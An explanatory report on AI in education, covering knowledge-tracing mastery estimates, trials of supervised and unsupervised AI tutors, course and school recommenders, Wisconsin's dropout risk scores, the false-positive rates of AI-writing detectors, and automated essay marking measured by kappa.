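Suppose the student answers her first fractions exercise correctly. The probability that she had learned the skill and did not slip is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. The probability that she had not learned it and guessed correctly is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.180. The total probability of a correct answer is therefore 0.275, and the probability that she had learned the skill when she answered rises from 0.10 to 0.095 / 0.275, or about 0.35.

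The platform then allows for the chance that she learned something from the exercise. It adds a quarter of the remaining 0.65, which brings the estimate to 0.51.

In general, if L is the estimate before an answer, the calculation is:

- after a correct answer, L × (1 − slip) / [L × (1 − slip) + (1 − L) × guess]
- after an incorrect answer, L × slip / [L × slip + (1 − L) × (1 − guess)]
- in both cases, add the learning rate × (1 − the result).

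| Answers so far | Estimate after the last answer | Estimate after allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Correct, correct | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Correct, incorrect | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Incorrect | 0.01 | 0.26 |

As *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) explains, tutoring systems use this estimate to decide when a student should move to the next skill or set of problems. *BEAGLE* counts a skill as mastered once the estimate reaches 0.7. With that threshold, two correct answers would move a student from fractions to equations, while a correct answer followed by an incorrect one would give her another fractions exercise. If the developer raised the threshold to 0.9, she would need a third correct answer. Setting the threshold is therefore a decision about how much practice students get, and a teacher may never see the threshold.

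In the last row of the table, a student whose only answer is wrong ends with a higher estimate than the 0.10 she started with, because the method assumes that students can learn from an exercise even when they get it wrong. Even if this is true on average, it may not be true of her.

The standard method also ignores forgetting, though newer versions such as *StanBKT* (2026) include it, and it uses only whether an answer was right. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this works badly for programming, where students rarely write a correct program at the first attempt. Their platform uses a language model to judge how many serious attempts a student made and how productively she talked to the chatbot. From this it estimates her starting level, how fast she learns and how far she could get. It then simulates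 many sequences of exercises, gives her the first exercise from the sequence with the best predicted result, and repeats the process after she finishes.

Chung and colleagues tested this in the Taipei course, which ran for about five months in ten high schools. All students had the same lessons and chatbot. The algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for a random half of the students, while the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without digital devices. Beginners gained 0.22, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The students with the algorithm completed about as many problems as the others, but seem to have gained by spending more time on them.

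This is unusually direct evidence about the choice of exercise, because nothing else differed between the groups. It does not show that the algorithm chooses better than a teacher would, since the comparison was with a fixed list. Most trials test a whole product. NFER's *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, for example, reports a trial of the tutoring platform Maths-Whizz with 10,369 pupils in 63 schools. Pupils with access made one additional month's progress in maths, but the trial did not isolate the effect of the choice of exercises.

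### Trials of supervised AI tutors

In early designs, the AI advised the tutor and never wrote to the student. Tutor CoPilot, which Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford presented in 2024, suggested what human tutors might say next. Fesler and colleagues conclude that AI support for tutors can improve students' results and can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors.

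Eedi and Google's LearnLM team let an AI draft the tutor's messages throughout a conversation. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes their trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When students got a question wrong, one group received a prewritten hint and the other entered a text chat. For each chat, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor would write alone or supervise LearnLM, a model Google had trained for teaching. Seventeen experienced teachers worked in both roles.

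LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% counting those with edits of only one or two characters, such as a deleted emoji. The tutors most often edited messages to change the pace (44.3% of edits), often because the model kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. Another 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone.

| Result | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human tutor |
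|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any correct answer in the unit after help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point lead over human tutors in the last row attracted the most attention, but its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so there may be no difference. A teacher approved every message from the model, so the trial measured how well a supervised model teaches. *Research Notes*, a Stanford summary, goes beyond this evidence when it concludes that AI can work as a reliable instructional tool "on its own".

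A larger trial followed in 2026. According to the plan in Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each student would stay in one of four groups: standard practice material, a human tutor, a supervised AI tutor, or a supervised AI tutor with information about the student's earlier work. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports the results for 1,179 students in ten schools. Students with any kind of tutor answered 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% after standard practice. But after ten weeks, students with AI or human tutors scored no higher on Star Maths, a broad standardised test, than students without a tutor. Giving the AI tutor information about students' earlier work made little difference.

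The trial may have missed a small effect. Only 916 students took Star Maths both before and after it, and according to the plan, the trial had an estimated 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two AI groups. Still, the result makes it harder to interpret the 2025 figures as lasting progress.

Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, told The 74 that having expert tutors monitor the AI is expensive and "not a scalable solution". In September 2026 Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 students in which the AI writes to students directly and a person steps in only if a conversation goes wrong. Each message takes effect unless someone intervenes, so the choice of what to tell the student moves from step 1 to step 4.

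Google has already tested AI tutoring without anyone approving each message. Its *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. In half the classes, pairs of students used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks questions and rarely gives solutions. Their results improved by 0.258 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Students who were already good at maths gained more. The teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards, so the trial tested a way of teaching with AI rather than the chatbot alone.

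### Accuracy and the cost of checking

Assistive tools make mistakes. *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, December 2026) reported on a study in which one AI tool struggled to give students good feedback. The 2025 Eedi trial supports the usual view that a person can catch such errors with little effort. Tutors left three in four drafts unchanged, and the median edit changed only 59 characters. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful. However, they looked for errors only among the messages they had edited, so the count would not include any that they had approved without noticing. People tend to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it.

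The reply is most convincing for a lesson plan or a worksheet, which a teacher can check before the lesson and use with a whole class. It is less convincing for individual tutoring, as Groot's remark about cost shows. A student who uses a chatbot alone has to catch its errors herself, even though she is using it because she does not understand the topic.

Errors in choosing exercises are even harder to catch. If a platform underestimates a student, it gives her another fractions exercise that is correct and well written. To catch the error, the teacher would have to notice that the student did not need this exercise or the four before it.

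### Data about students

A tool with little authority may still collect a lot of data. The Taipei platform kept time-stamped records of every chat message, code edit and submission, which the algorithm needed to choose the next problem. Google recorded all 113,344 messages in the Sierra Leone trial and automatically removed identifying information before analysing them. The five-step scale does not cover data collection, so a school has to examine data protection separately, even for a tool at step 1.

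Closer supervision of AI tools can reduce students' privacy. A tutor who approves an AI's messages has to read what the student wrote, and Viberg and colleagues note that overseeing AI often requires extensive data collection. Ma and colleagues warn that students who feel watched may ask fewer questions. Their dashboard protects students' privacy by giving instructors a summary instead of the transcript, but instructors then have to rely on the AI's account of the chat.

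### Dependence and loss of skill

Students may do well with an AI tool but learn less from the work. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment by Bastani and others with about 1,000 high school students. Those who practised with a standard GPT-4 chatbot later did worse without it, while a version with safeguards reduced the harm.

Other experiments found lasting gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay, and let a random group use AI. That group scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Students who had the AI write for them submitted better essays in the first session but lost that advantage when they wrote without it.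 These students chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found better results in supervised exams among 7,200 students whose instructors had designed the AI tools.

Who decides when the AI helps also seems to matter, and the effect differs between students. Dai and colleagues ran two five-week experiments in high school physics. When students had to use the system's recommendations, high achievers became worse at regulating their own learning and their achievement did not improve. When students could ask for help as they wished, high achievers improved but lower achievers became less autonomous, so a school can't solve the problem of dependence just by giving every student more control.

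The research is growing quickly. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), the November update of the review by Fesler and colleagues, counts 52 causal studies, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools.

There is much less evidence on whether teachers lose skills. Contractor and Reyes cite mixed results from other professions. An AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, and software developers who learned a new programming library with AI did worse on a test without it. In the 2025 Eedi trial, three of the five tutors interviewed said that supervising LearnLM had taught them something about teaching. All five had at least six years of experience. A new teacher who has never planned a term without AI may be more like the junior lawyers, but that is an untested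 guess.

### When practice starts to count

In Taipei, students had to complete the homework on the platform and pass the final exam to earn a certificate valid for college applications. The homework counted only for completion, and the exam measured what students could do without help. A school could go further and use the platform's mastery estimates for a fifth of each student's maths grade.

The estimates are better suited to selecting exercises, their original purpose, than to grading. With the numbers above, a student who has not learned to add fractions, and learns nothing from the first exercise, has a 4% chance of guessing two answers in a row correctly. The platform would then estimate her mastery at 0.87. If the estimate is used only to select exercises, she will probably struggle with the next topic, and she or her teacher can return to fractions. If it is also used for grading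 and the term ends before they do, the lucky guesses count toward her grade.

Students also get help while they practise. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) found that an AI tutor raised students' homework scores in a course on mathematical proofs but did not improve their exam results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which analyses logs from the adaptive platform ALEKS, found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they built. A grade based on practice may therefore reward the student who had the most help. It also gives students a reason to ask a chatbot elsewhere instead of asking for a hint on the platform, which records the request.

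By counting the platform's estimates toward grades, the school has added a decision about grades. That decision is at step 4 if the teacher reviews the platform's share of each grade before it counts, and at step 5 if not. The change from formative to summative use can also bring different legal duties. The student's screen may look the same, so the school has to tell her about the change before she starts the first exercise that counts.

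## Recommendations, risk scores and misconduct flags

When a school counts a platform's mastery estimate towards a grade, the estimate changes the grade directly. Many other systems affect a student only through a person who reads the output, such as a family with a list of suggested schools, a counsellor with a risk score, or a lecturer who sees an essay flagged as probably AI-written. These systems inform (step 2) or recommend (step 3) on the five-step scale, and the reader is free to ignore them. In practice, how free the reader is depends on what the screen shows, who reads it and which rules the institution attaches to it.

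### Information, recommendations and defaults

A recommendation differs from information in that it proposes an option, which a person can decline. A default is an option that takes effect if the person does nothing.

*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes high school admissions in New York City, which illustrate the difference between information, a recommendation and a default. Students rank the programmes they want from more than 900, and a central algorithm matches each student to one. The city gives all applicants information by showing whether their chance of an offer from a programme is high (at least 99%), medium or low (less than 1%). In autumn 2025 it also made a recommendation by emailing some families a list of programmes to consider. If it had added those programmes to the application form and left families to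 delete the ones they did not want, it would have set a default.

Some messages fall in between. The city's application portal warns families who have listed no programme where their chance of admission is high. The warning does not name a programme, but it clearly suggests they should change their list.

Universities give students both information and recommendations about courses. *Insights into undergraduate pathways using course load analytics* (2022) describes CARTA, which shows students the past grades and ratings of each course, and other systems that propose courses based on a student's earlier enrolments.

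### How a screen steers a free choice

A student with hundreds of courses to choose from will read about only a few, so the order in which a recommender lists them matters. According to *Skill-based Explanations for Serendipitous Course Recommendation* (2025), developers have built recommenders on students' interests, past enrolments and predicted grades. Suppose a student loves physics but has average marks. A list sorted by interest might start with astrophysics, while one sorted by predicted grade might start with an easier course and put astrophysics on page four. She can enrol in either course, but she is much more likely to consider the one she sees first.

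Borchers and colleagues warn that systems designed to maximise predicted success may steer some students towards "safer" courses and away from advanced ones. A student who never saw an advanced course has not decided against it. Recommenders can also widen students' choices. In *Combating the Filter Bubble* (2019), 70 students rated ten courses from each of five algorithms and were asked whether they had already known about each course.

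Pre-selection influences students more than ranking does. If the recommended course is already ticked on the enrolment form, a student who wants a different course has to notice the tick and remove it. If the university also enrols students in it when they never open the form, the recommendation has become a delegated decision (step 4).

Verghis, Jose and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond personalization*, argue that students should be able to see why a system recommends something and to override it. This is an opinion article without new data, but the demand is reasonable. However, being able to override a recommendation does not help much with options the system doesn't show, because a student can't ask for a course she has never heard of. To find it, she needs a complete, searchable list.

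### The same recommender for a student and for an adviser

Suppose a course recommender suggests introductory statistics to a student who wants the advanced course. At one college, she sees the suggestion on her own screen, ignores it and enrols in advanced statistics.

Another college uses the same software and data but shows the suggestion to the adviser who has to approve her enrolment. He sees it next to her request, which he may refuse. To get into the advanced course, she has to persuade him, possibly without knowing that a program has suggested something else.

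The recommender is at step 3 in both colleges. At the second, however, the adviser can veto the student's choice, and the suggestion gives him a reason to do so. The same software therefore has more authority over her enrolment there. The step number alone does not show this difference. It also matters who can stop the suggestion, which is the student at the first college and the adviser at the second.

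An adviser can help a student decide whether to follow a course recommendation. He may know about an evening course that is missing from her record, or talk her out of a poor suggestion. But the approval procedure can also influence students' choices. If the college immediately approves every request that matches the recommendation and makes all other students wait two weeks for a meeting, many will take the recommended course to avoid the wait, even if the adviser never refuses anyone.

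### A trial of school recommendations

The New York emails were part of a randomised trial by Chiang and colleagues. They chose middle schools that had sent few students to high-performing high schools, and randomly assigned some of these middle schools to receive recommendations. Parents or guardians of 444 applicants got emails listing high-performing programmes within 45 minutes of home where the applicant's chance of an offer was high. For the 822 applicants in the control group, the researchers worked out which programmes they would have recommended.

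| Result | With recommendations | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked a recommended programme | 16.4% | 10.5% |
| Received a place at a recommended programme | 5.6% | 3.3% |

The difference in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011), while the evidence for a difference in the second is weaker (p = 0.071). Both groups could see their chances of an offer, so the trial comes close to measuring the effect of adding a recommendation to that information. It does not separate the effect of naming programmes from that of the extra attention of a personal email and, for some families, a reminder.

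About five in six families listed none of the programmes the city recommended. In a small survey after the application deadline, the most common reason was that the programmes did not match the student's academic interests. These families seem to have been free to decline.

Families had no say in which recommendations they received. In simulations where the city recommended every good programme to every eligible student, so many students applied to the same programmes that some with a 99% chance of an offer lost their places. The effect was worst for students with few good programmes nearby. Chiang and colleagues therefore capped the number of recommendations for each programme, and no student in the trial was rejected by a programme the city had recommended to them.

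Because of the cap, the system also decides who hears about scarce places. A family can ignore a recommendation it receives, but it cannot act on one that went to somebody else. The five-step scale does not capture this authority well because it is applied to one student's decision at a time.

### How a dropout risk score works

An early warning system is software that identifies students who are likely to drop out. It can be as simple as a rule that alerts staff when a student's average grade falls below a certain level. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) points out that machine learning can find patterns that school leaders miss, but that small districts may have too few past students to train a model and may need data from elsewhere.

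Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, known as DEWS, scored the state's middle school students from 2012 to 2023. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, explain how it worked:

1. The state collected more than 40 facts about each student and her surroundings, including test scores, family income, race and the size of her school.
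2. It trained models on earlier students whose outcomes it already knew. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21, for example, learned from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.
3. The models estimated each current student's probability of graduating on time.
4. The system added and subtracted a margin of error, usually about 0.03, and compared the resulting range with a cut-off of 0.785.

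A student with a score of 0.70 had a range of 0.67 to 0.73, entirely below the cut-off, so she received the high-risk label. A score of 0.78 had a range of 0.75 to 0.81, which included the cut-off, so it meant moderate risk. A score of 0.90 meant low risk. About 11% of students received the high-risk label each year and 6% the moderate one.

DEWS showed schools a list of names marked green, yellow or red, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). School counsellors mainly used it to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The state advised schools to start with the high-risk students but did not require it. This puts DEWS at step 2, with some advice about which students to prioritise.

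Who sees the colour also matters. Purdue University's Course Signals shows students a similar traffic light, according to *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016). A student who sees a red light can change how she studies or point out that the data are wrong, but the light may also discourage her. In Wisconsin the scores went to school staff, so a student could respond only if somebody told her about her colour.

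### What the Wisconsin scores achieved

Perdomo and colleagues compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students did, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk and just under 70% of the high-risk students. If we picked at random one student who graduated on time and one who did not, the score would rank them correctly about 80% of the time.

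The system therefore sorted students fairly well, but most of those it marked red still graduated on time. This is a good reason not to treat the label as a final judgment. The red labels were not necessarily all mistakes, because high risk never meant that a student was certain to drop out, and some may have graduated because the school helped them.

The scores were also less comparable between groups than they looked. Among students whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80%, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6. Both scores lead to a red label, but a counsellor who worked up from the lowest score would reach the White students first, even though the non-White students needed help just as much.

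Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped students by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Students just either side of the line between moderate and high risk are almost identical, but some are labelled yellow and others red. If the red label brings effective help, students just on the red side should graduate more often.

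They did, by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −2.0 to +11.6, so the label may have had no effect. Moving from low to moderate risk gave a difference of 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.1. These estimates apply to students near the cut-offs and are weak evidence about students with very low scores, whom teachers may have noticed without any software.

Perdomo and colleagues also summarise earlier randomised trials of other early warning systems, whose results are not much more encouraging. In one trial with 73 schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and the share of students with low average grades did not change. Another trial followed 41 schools for two years and had similar results.

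In the version of their Wisconsin study presented at a conference in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues still could not rule out that the system had no benefit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that Wisconsin gave schools no firm instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what help students received. Without such records, it is hard to know whether schools failed to act on the warnings or gave help that did not work.

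### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on data about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income. They then tested both on about 40,000 students. Of the 11% of students the full model ranked as highest risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the same share ranked highest risk by the school and district model.

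The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. Suppose tutoring raises any student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, unless it is already close to 100%. Tutoring 1,000 students from either group would produce about 50 more graduates.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that help works equally well in both groups. The paper did not test this, and help could work better in either group. Students chosen by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so a little help might be enough for them. But some kinds of support may work best for the students whom only an individual score would find.

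A school-level approach needs less personal data and can direct money towards smaller classes or better buildings, which no individual score can do. Perdomo called it "much more actionable" (The Markup, 2023). The approach's main weakness is that it overlooks struggling students in successful schools. In the test, about 10% of students were outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The argument also relies on Wisconsin's severe segregation between districts, and Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying it to places such as New York City.

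The school-level approach changes the decision. The state would decide which schools get more money, and teachers would decide which of their students need help, without seeing a colour-coded risk label next to each name.

### Flags that can start a misconduct case

An AI-writing detector estimates whether software wrote a text, and exam-monitoring software flags moments in a recording when, for example, a student looks away from the screen. Both produce information for the lecturer, and if the lecturer ignores the flag, the student keeps her mark.

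However, a flag can start a misconduct case, and decision authority includes the power to start a decision. Opening a case and punishing the student are best treated as separate decisions. If a lecturer reads the flag and decides whether to report the student, the software is at step 2 for both. If the university automatically opens a case for every score above 80%, the software decides who is investigated. That is step 4 if someone can stop the case before it opens. The software remains at step 2 for the punishment, which a panel decides. Even a student whom the panel clears may spend weeks defending herself.

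A flag for AI writing is also harder to contest than a finding of plagiarism. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism-detection tools, points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that those tools could produce the copied source. An AI detector gives a number but no source to compare with the essay.

The meaning of an AI detector's score can be unclear. A result of "98% AI-generated", an example from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI. A student who asked a chatbot to improve two sentences might be guilty under one reading but not another.

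### How often detectors accuse human writers

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Goldbach still uses it as evidence that detectors fail, but *Who Wrote This?* notes that the figure may not apply to current systems.

More recent results vary widely between products. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. One flagged none of the texts and another flagged all of them.

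Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested the commercial detector GPTZero on real application essays for a US master's programme. In the three years before ChatGPT, it classified 0.1% to 0.3% of essays as AI-written with high confidence. They found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often. But in the last of those years, also counting less certain results and essays labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing raised the error rate from 0.3% to 1.6%.

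Before choosing an AI detector, a university can set the highest rate of false accusations it will accept. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call this limit a policy cap. Of the detectors they tested, only Pangram met a 0.5% cap without losing overall accuracy.

### From an error rate to wrongly flagged students

A false-positive rate is the share of human-written essays that a detector flags. But a lecturer looking at a flagged essay needs to know how likely it is that the student wrote it. That likelihood also depends on the base rate, the share of all essays that AI wrote.

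Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three AI-writing detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Originality.ai also caught 296 of 297 passages that AI had written from a simple prompt.

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by AI, using a detector with Originality.ai's error rates. The detector flags practically all of the 50 AI-written essays, but also about 36 (3.8%) of the 950 human-written ones. Of the 86 flagged students, 36 (42%) wrote their own essays.

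In general, if b is the base rate, f the false-positive rate and d the share of AI-written essays that the detector catches, the share of flags that are wrong is:

f × (1 − b) / [f × (1 − b) + d × b]

The table repeats the calculation for other base rates and for the 0.3% that Isley and colleagues found for GPTZero in the last year before ChatGPT. It uses the same catch rate throughout to keep the comparison simple.

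| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags at 3.8% | Share of flags that are wrong | Wrong flags at 0.3% | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 38 | 79% | 3 | 23% |
| 50 | 50 | 36 | 42% | 3 | 5% |
| 200 | 199 | 31 | 13% | 2 | 1% |

The same flag is therefore much weaker evidence in a class where hardly anyone uses AI than in one where many students do. The 3.8% may be too high for ordinary essays, because 16 of the 19 errors were in fiction and Epoch AI used work by well-known writers instead of students. But the table makes the detector look too good at catching AI text. When Epoch AI asked models to imitate a particular author's style, Originality.ai missed 18% of the passages. Missed AI essays reduce the number of correct flags, so a larger share of the remaining flags is wrong.

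A good detector's flags can be mostly correct where AI use is common. In 2025 GPTZero flagged 29.4% of the essays in the admissions study. If it still flagged at most 0.3% of human-written essays, at most about one flag in a hundred was wrong.

Small error rates add up over several essays, though. Applicants to the master's programme submitted at least five each, and in the year with an error rate of 0.3% per essay, GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.4% of applicants at least once. For a student who writes 40 essays during a degree, the risk of at least one false flag would be about 11% if the errors were independent. They may not be, since GPTZero could repeatedly flag a student whose natural style resembles AI writing. The same problem affects exam monitoring, where one long recording contains many moments that the software could flag.

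### What a flag can prove

Even a correct flag does not establish misconduct. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite published abstracts to improve the prose. Detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of these rewrites as AI, depending on the detector and the age of the abstract, although the ideas were the original authors' own. When the researchers ran AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, the detectors caught fewer than 4%.

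These were abstracts, not student essays, and the model was free to change more than grammar. Still, the result is worrying for a university that lets students polish their language with AI, because a student who follows the rules may be more likely to be accused than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it.

Karr and colleagues conclude that a score should never be the only evidence of misconduct. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) is more favourable to detectors and supports responsible use over a ban, but it also recommends additional evidence, such as keystroke logs or a comparison with supervised writing.

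Abolishing detectors would not stop people from suspecting AI use. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied did not use a detector, but its staff still gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. In a test where GPTZero classified half the essays as AI-written, about a third of the staff's suspicions were about essays it classified as human-written. An applicant who loses points this way never learns of the suspicion, while a student in a formal misconduct case can at least respond to it.

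Washington State University cancelled its contract for an AI detector in February 2026. According to an internal memo cited in Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), the detector had probably flagged almost 1,500 assignments wrongly in a single term, based on an error rate of 1%. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence.

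## Systems that mark students' work

A marking program produces the mark itself, whereas an AI detector's score only gives a lecturer a reason to look at an essay again. Whether a person also reads the essay depends on how the school or exam board organises the marking.

### Four ways to divide the marking

Suppose an examiner would give a student's exam essay 6 marks out of 10, and a marking program would give it 9. Ofqual's January 2026 working paper describes several ways to combine human and automated marks. The table lists the main ones, starting with the one that gives the program the least authority.

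| Design | What happens to the essay | The student's mark |
|---|---|---|
| AI checks human marks | The examiner gives 6, and the gap between 6 and 9 sends the essay to a second examiner | Decided by the examiners |
| AI is the second marker | The exam board averages the two marks | 7.5 |
| AI marks first, and people re-mark a sample | The program gives 9, and an examiner reads the essay only if it is in the sample | 9, or 6 if it is in the sample |
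| AI marks alone | Nobody reads the essay | 9 |

A program that checks human marks does not set the mark, but it influences which essays get a second reading. If the examiner and the program both give 4 to an essay that deserves 7, nobody looks at it again. The examiner marks without seeing the program's mark, which avoids anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. An exam board could instead have examiners review every mark the program proposes, but Ofqual points out that this brings back anchoring and saves no time.

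When the board averages a program's mark with an examiner's, neither alone decides the result. This design fits poorly on the five-step scale because the average takes effect without anyone's approval, but the examiner's mark halves the effect of the program's errors. If the program awards three marks too many, the student gains only one and a half. A board can reduce the effect of errors further by sending large disagreements to another examiner.

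An exam board that re-marks a sample of essays is mainly testing the program, though it can truthfully say that people check the marking. A student whose essay is not in the sample gets a mark that nobody reviews unless she appeals, which is step 5, while another student in the same exam may get an examiner's mark. Ofqual sees this as a fairness problem because, in practice, people and software judge essays by slightly different criteria. It also asks what a board should do when a checker finds a wrong mark that nobody can explain. Re-marking only that essay would leave any similar errors in place, and re-marking every essay would cancel the savings.

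A board can also split the criteria, for example by letting software mark spelling and an examiner mark the argument. It then has to make sure the two do not reward the same quality twice.

### Four types of marking program

The simplest marking software follows a fixed rule. For a chemistry question with a one-word answer, it gives a mark to everyone who wrote "oxygen" or one of the misspellings that the principal examiner accepts. Essays need something more flexible, and Ofqual compares four types of program:

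- A feature-based engine measures features that its designers chose, such as the range of vocabulary. It learns from essays that people have marked how much weight to give each feature.
- A neural network trained on marked essays finds its own features in the text, and these may mean nothing to a human reader.
- A fine-tuned language model has already learned from a huge amount of other text, and its developers train it further on marked essays.
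- A prompted language model, such as GPT-4, gets the mark scheme and perhaps a few examples in its instructions. Nobody trains it on marked essays for the task.

| Property | Feature-based engine | Neural network | Fine-tuned language model | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can trace how it reached a mark | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same essay always gets the same mark | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
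| Its builders can specify all the training data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It may learn bias from human markers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It may learn bias from other text | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A prompted language model is attractive because one system could mark every question. This matters in England, where exam boards write new questions for each exam and almost never try them out first, so they have no marked answers to train a program on. However, research from 2024 and 2025 that Ofqual cites found that models trained for one essay question still tend to do better than general ones.

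Most students in England write their exams by hand, so software has to turn the script into digital text before a program can mark it. A language model that does this may replace an unusual word with a common one or silently correct a mistake. The marking program would then give the student credit for spelling that the model had corrected.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Exam boards usually test a marking program by comparing its marks with those of human markers. The simplest measure is the share of essays that get the same mark from both, but it treats a one-mark difference the same as a ten-mark difference.

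Quadratic weighted kappa takes the size of each difference into account. Its formula is

kappa = 1 − (observed difference / chance difference)

The observed difference is the average squared difference between the two marks for the same essay. The chance difference is the average squared difference if we paired the markers' marks at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

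Here are ten essays marked from 0 to 3 by an examiner and two programs:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Program A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Program A differs from the examiner by one mark on essays 4 and 10, so the observed difference is (1 + 1) / 10 = 0.2. The chance difference is the sum of the average squared marks (3.7 for the examiner and 3.5 for the program) minus twice the product of the average marks (both 1.7), which is 3.7 + 3.5 − 2 × 1.7 × 1.7 = 1.42. Kappa is 1 − 0.2 / 1.42, or about 0.86.

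Program B gives essay 10 a zero. The program's observed difference is (1 + 9) / 10 = 1.0, and its chance difference is 3.7 + 3.1 − 2 × 1.7 × 1.5 = 1.7. Its kappa is therefore only 0.41, although both programs agree exactly with the examiner on eight of the ten essays.

In a large exam, though, one badly wrong mark barely changes kappa. Among 10,000 essays with a similar spread of marks, a single zero for an essay worth 3 would lower kappa by less than 0.001. Because kappa measures agreement across the whole batch, a high value doesn't show that any particular student's essay was marked correctly.

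The benchmark an exam authority uses for kappa also matters. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, a question counts as performing poorly if the kappa between the engine and the final human score is more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human scorers. If the two human scorers reach only 0.60, an engine at 0.50 passes. For total essay scores, which have no such human comparison, Texas requires a kappa of at least 0.7. It also checks that the engine's average score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

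### Why agreement does not make a mark valid

A mark is valid if it measures what the exam is supposed to measure. Suppose the better essays in last year's exam also happened to be longer. If a program mostly rewarded length, its marks would still agree closely with the examiners' marks. If teachers then tell this year's students to write more, the program will give high marks for padding, and nobody could have detected this problem from last year's kappa.

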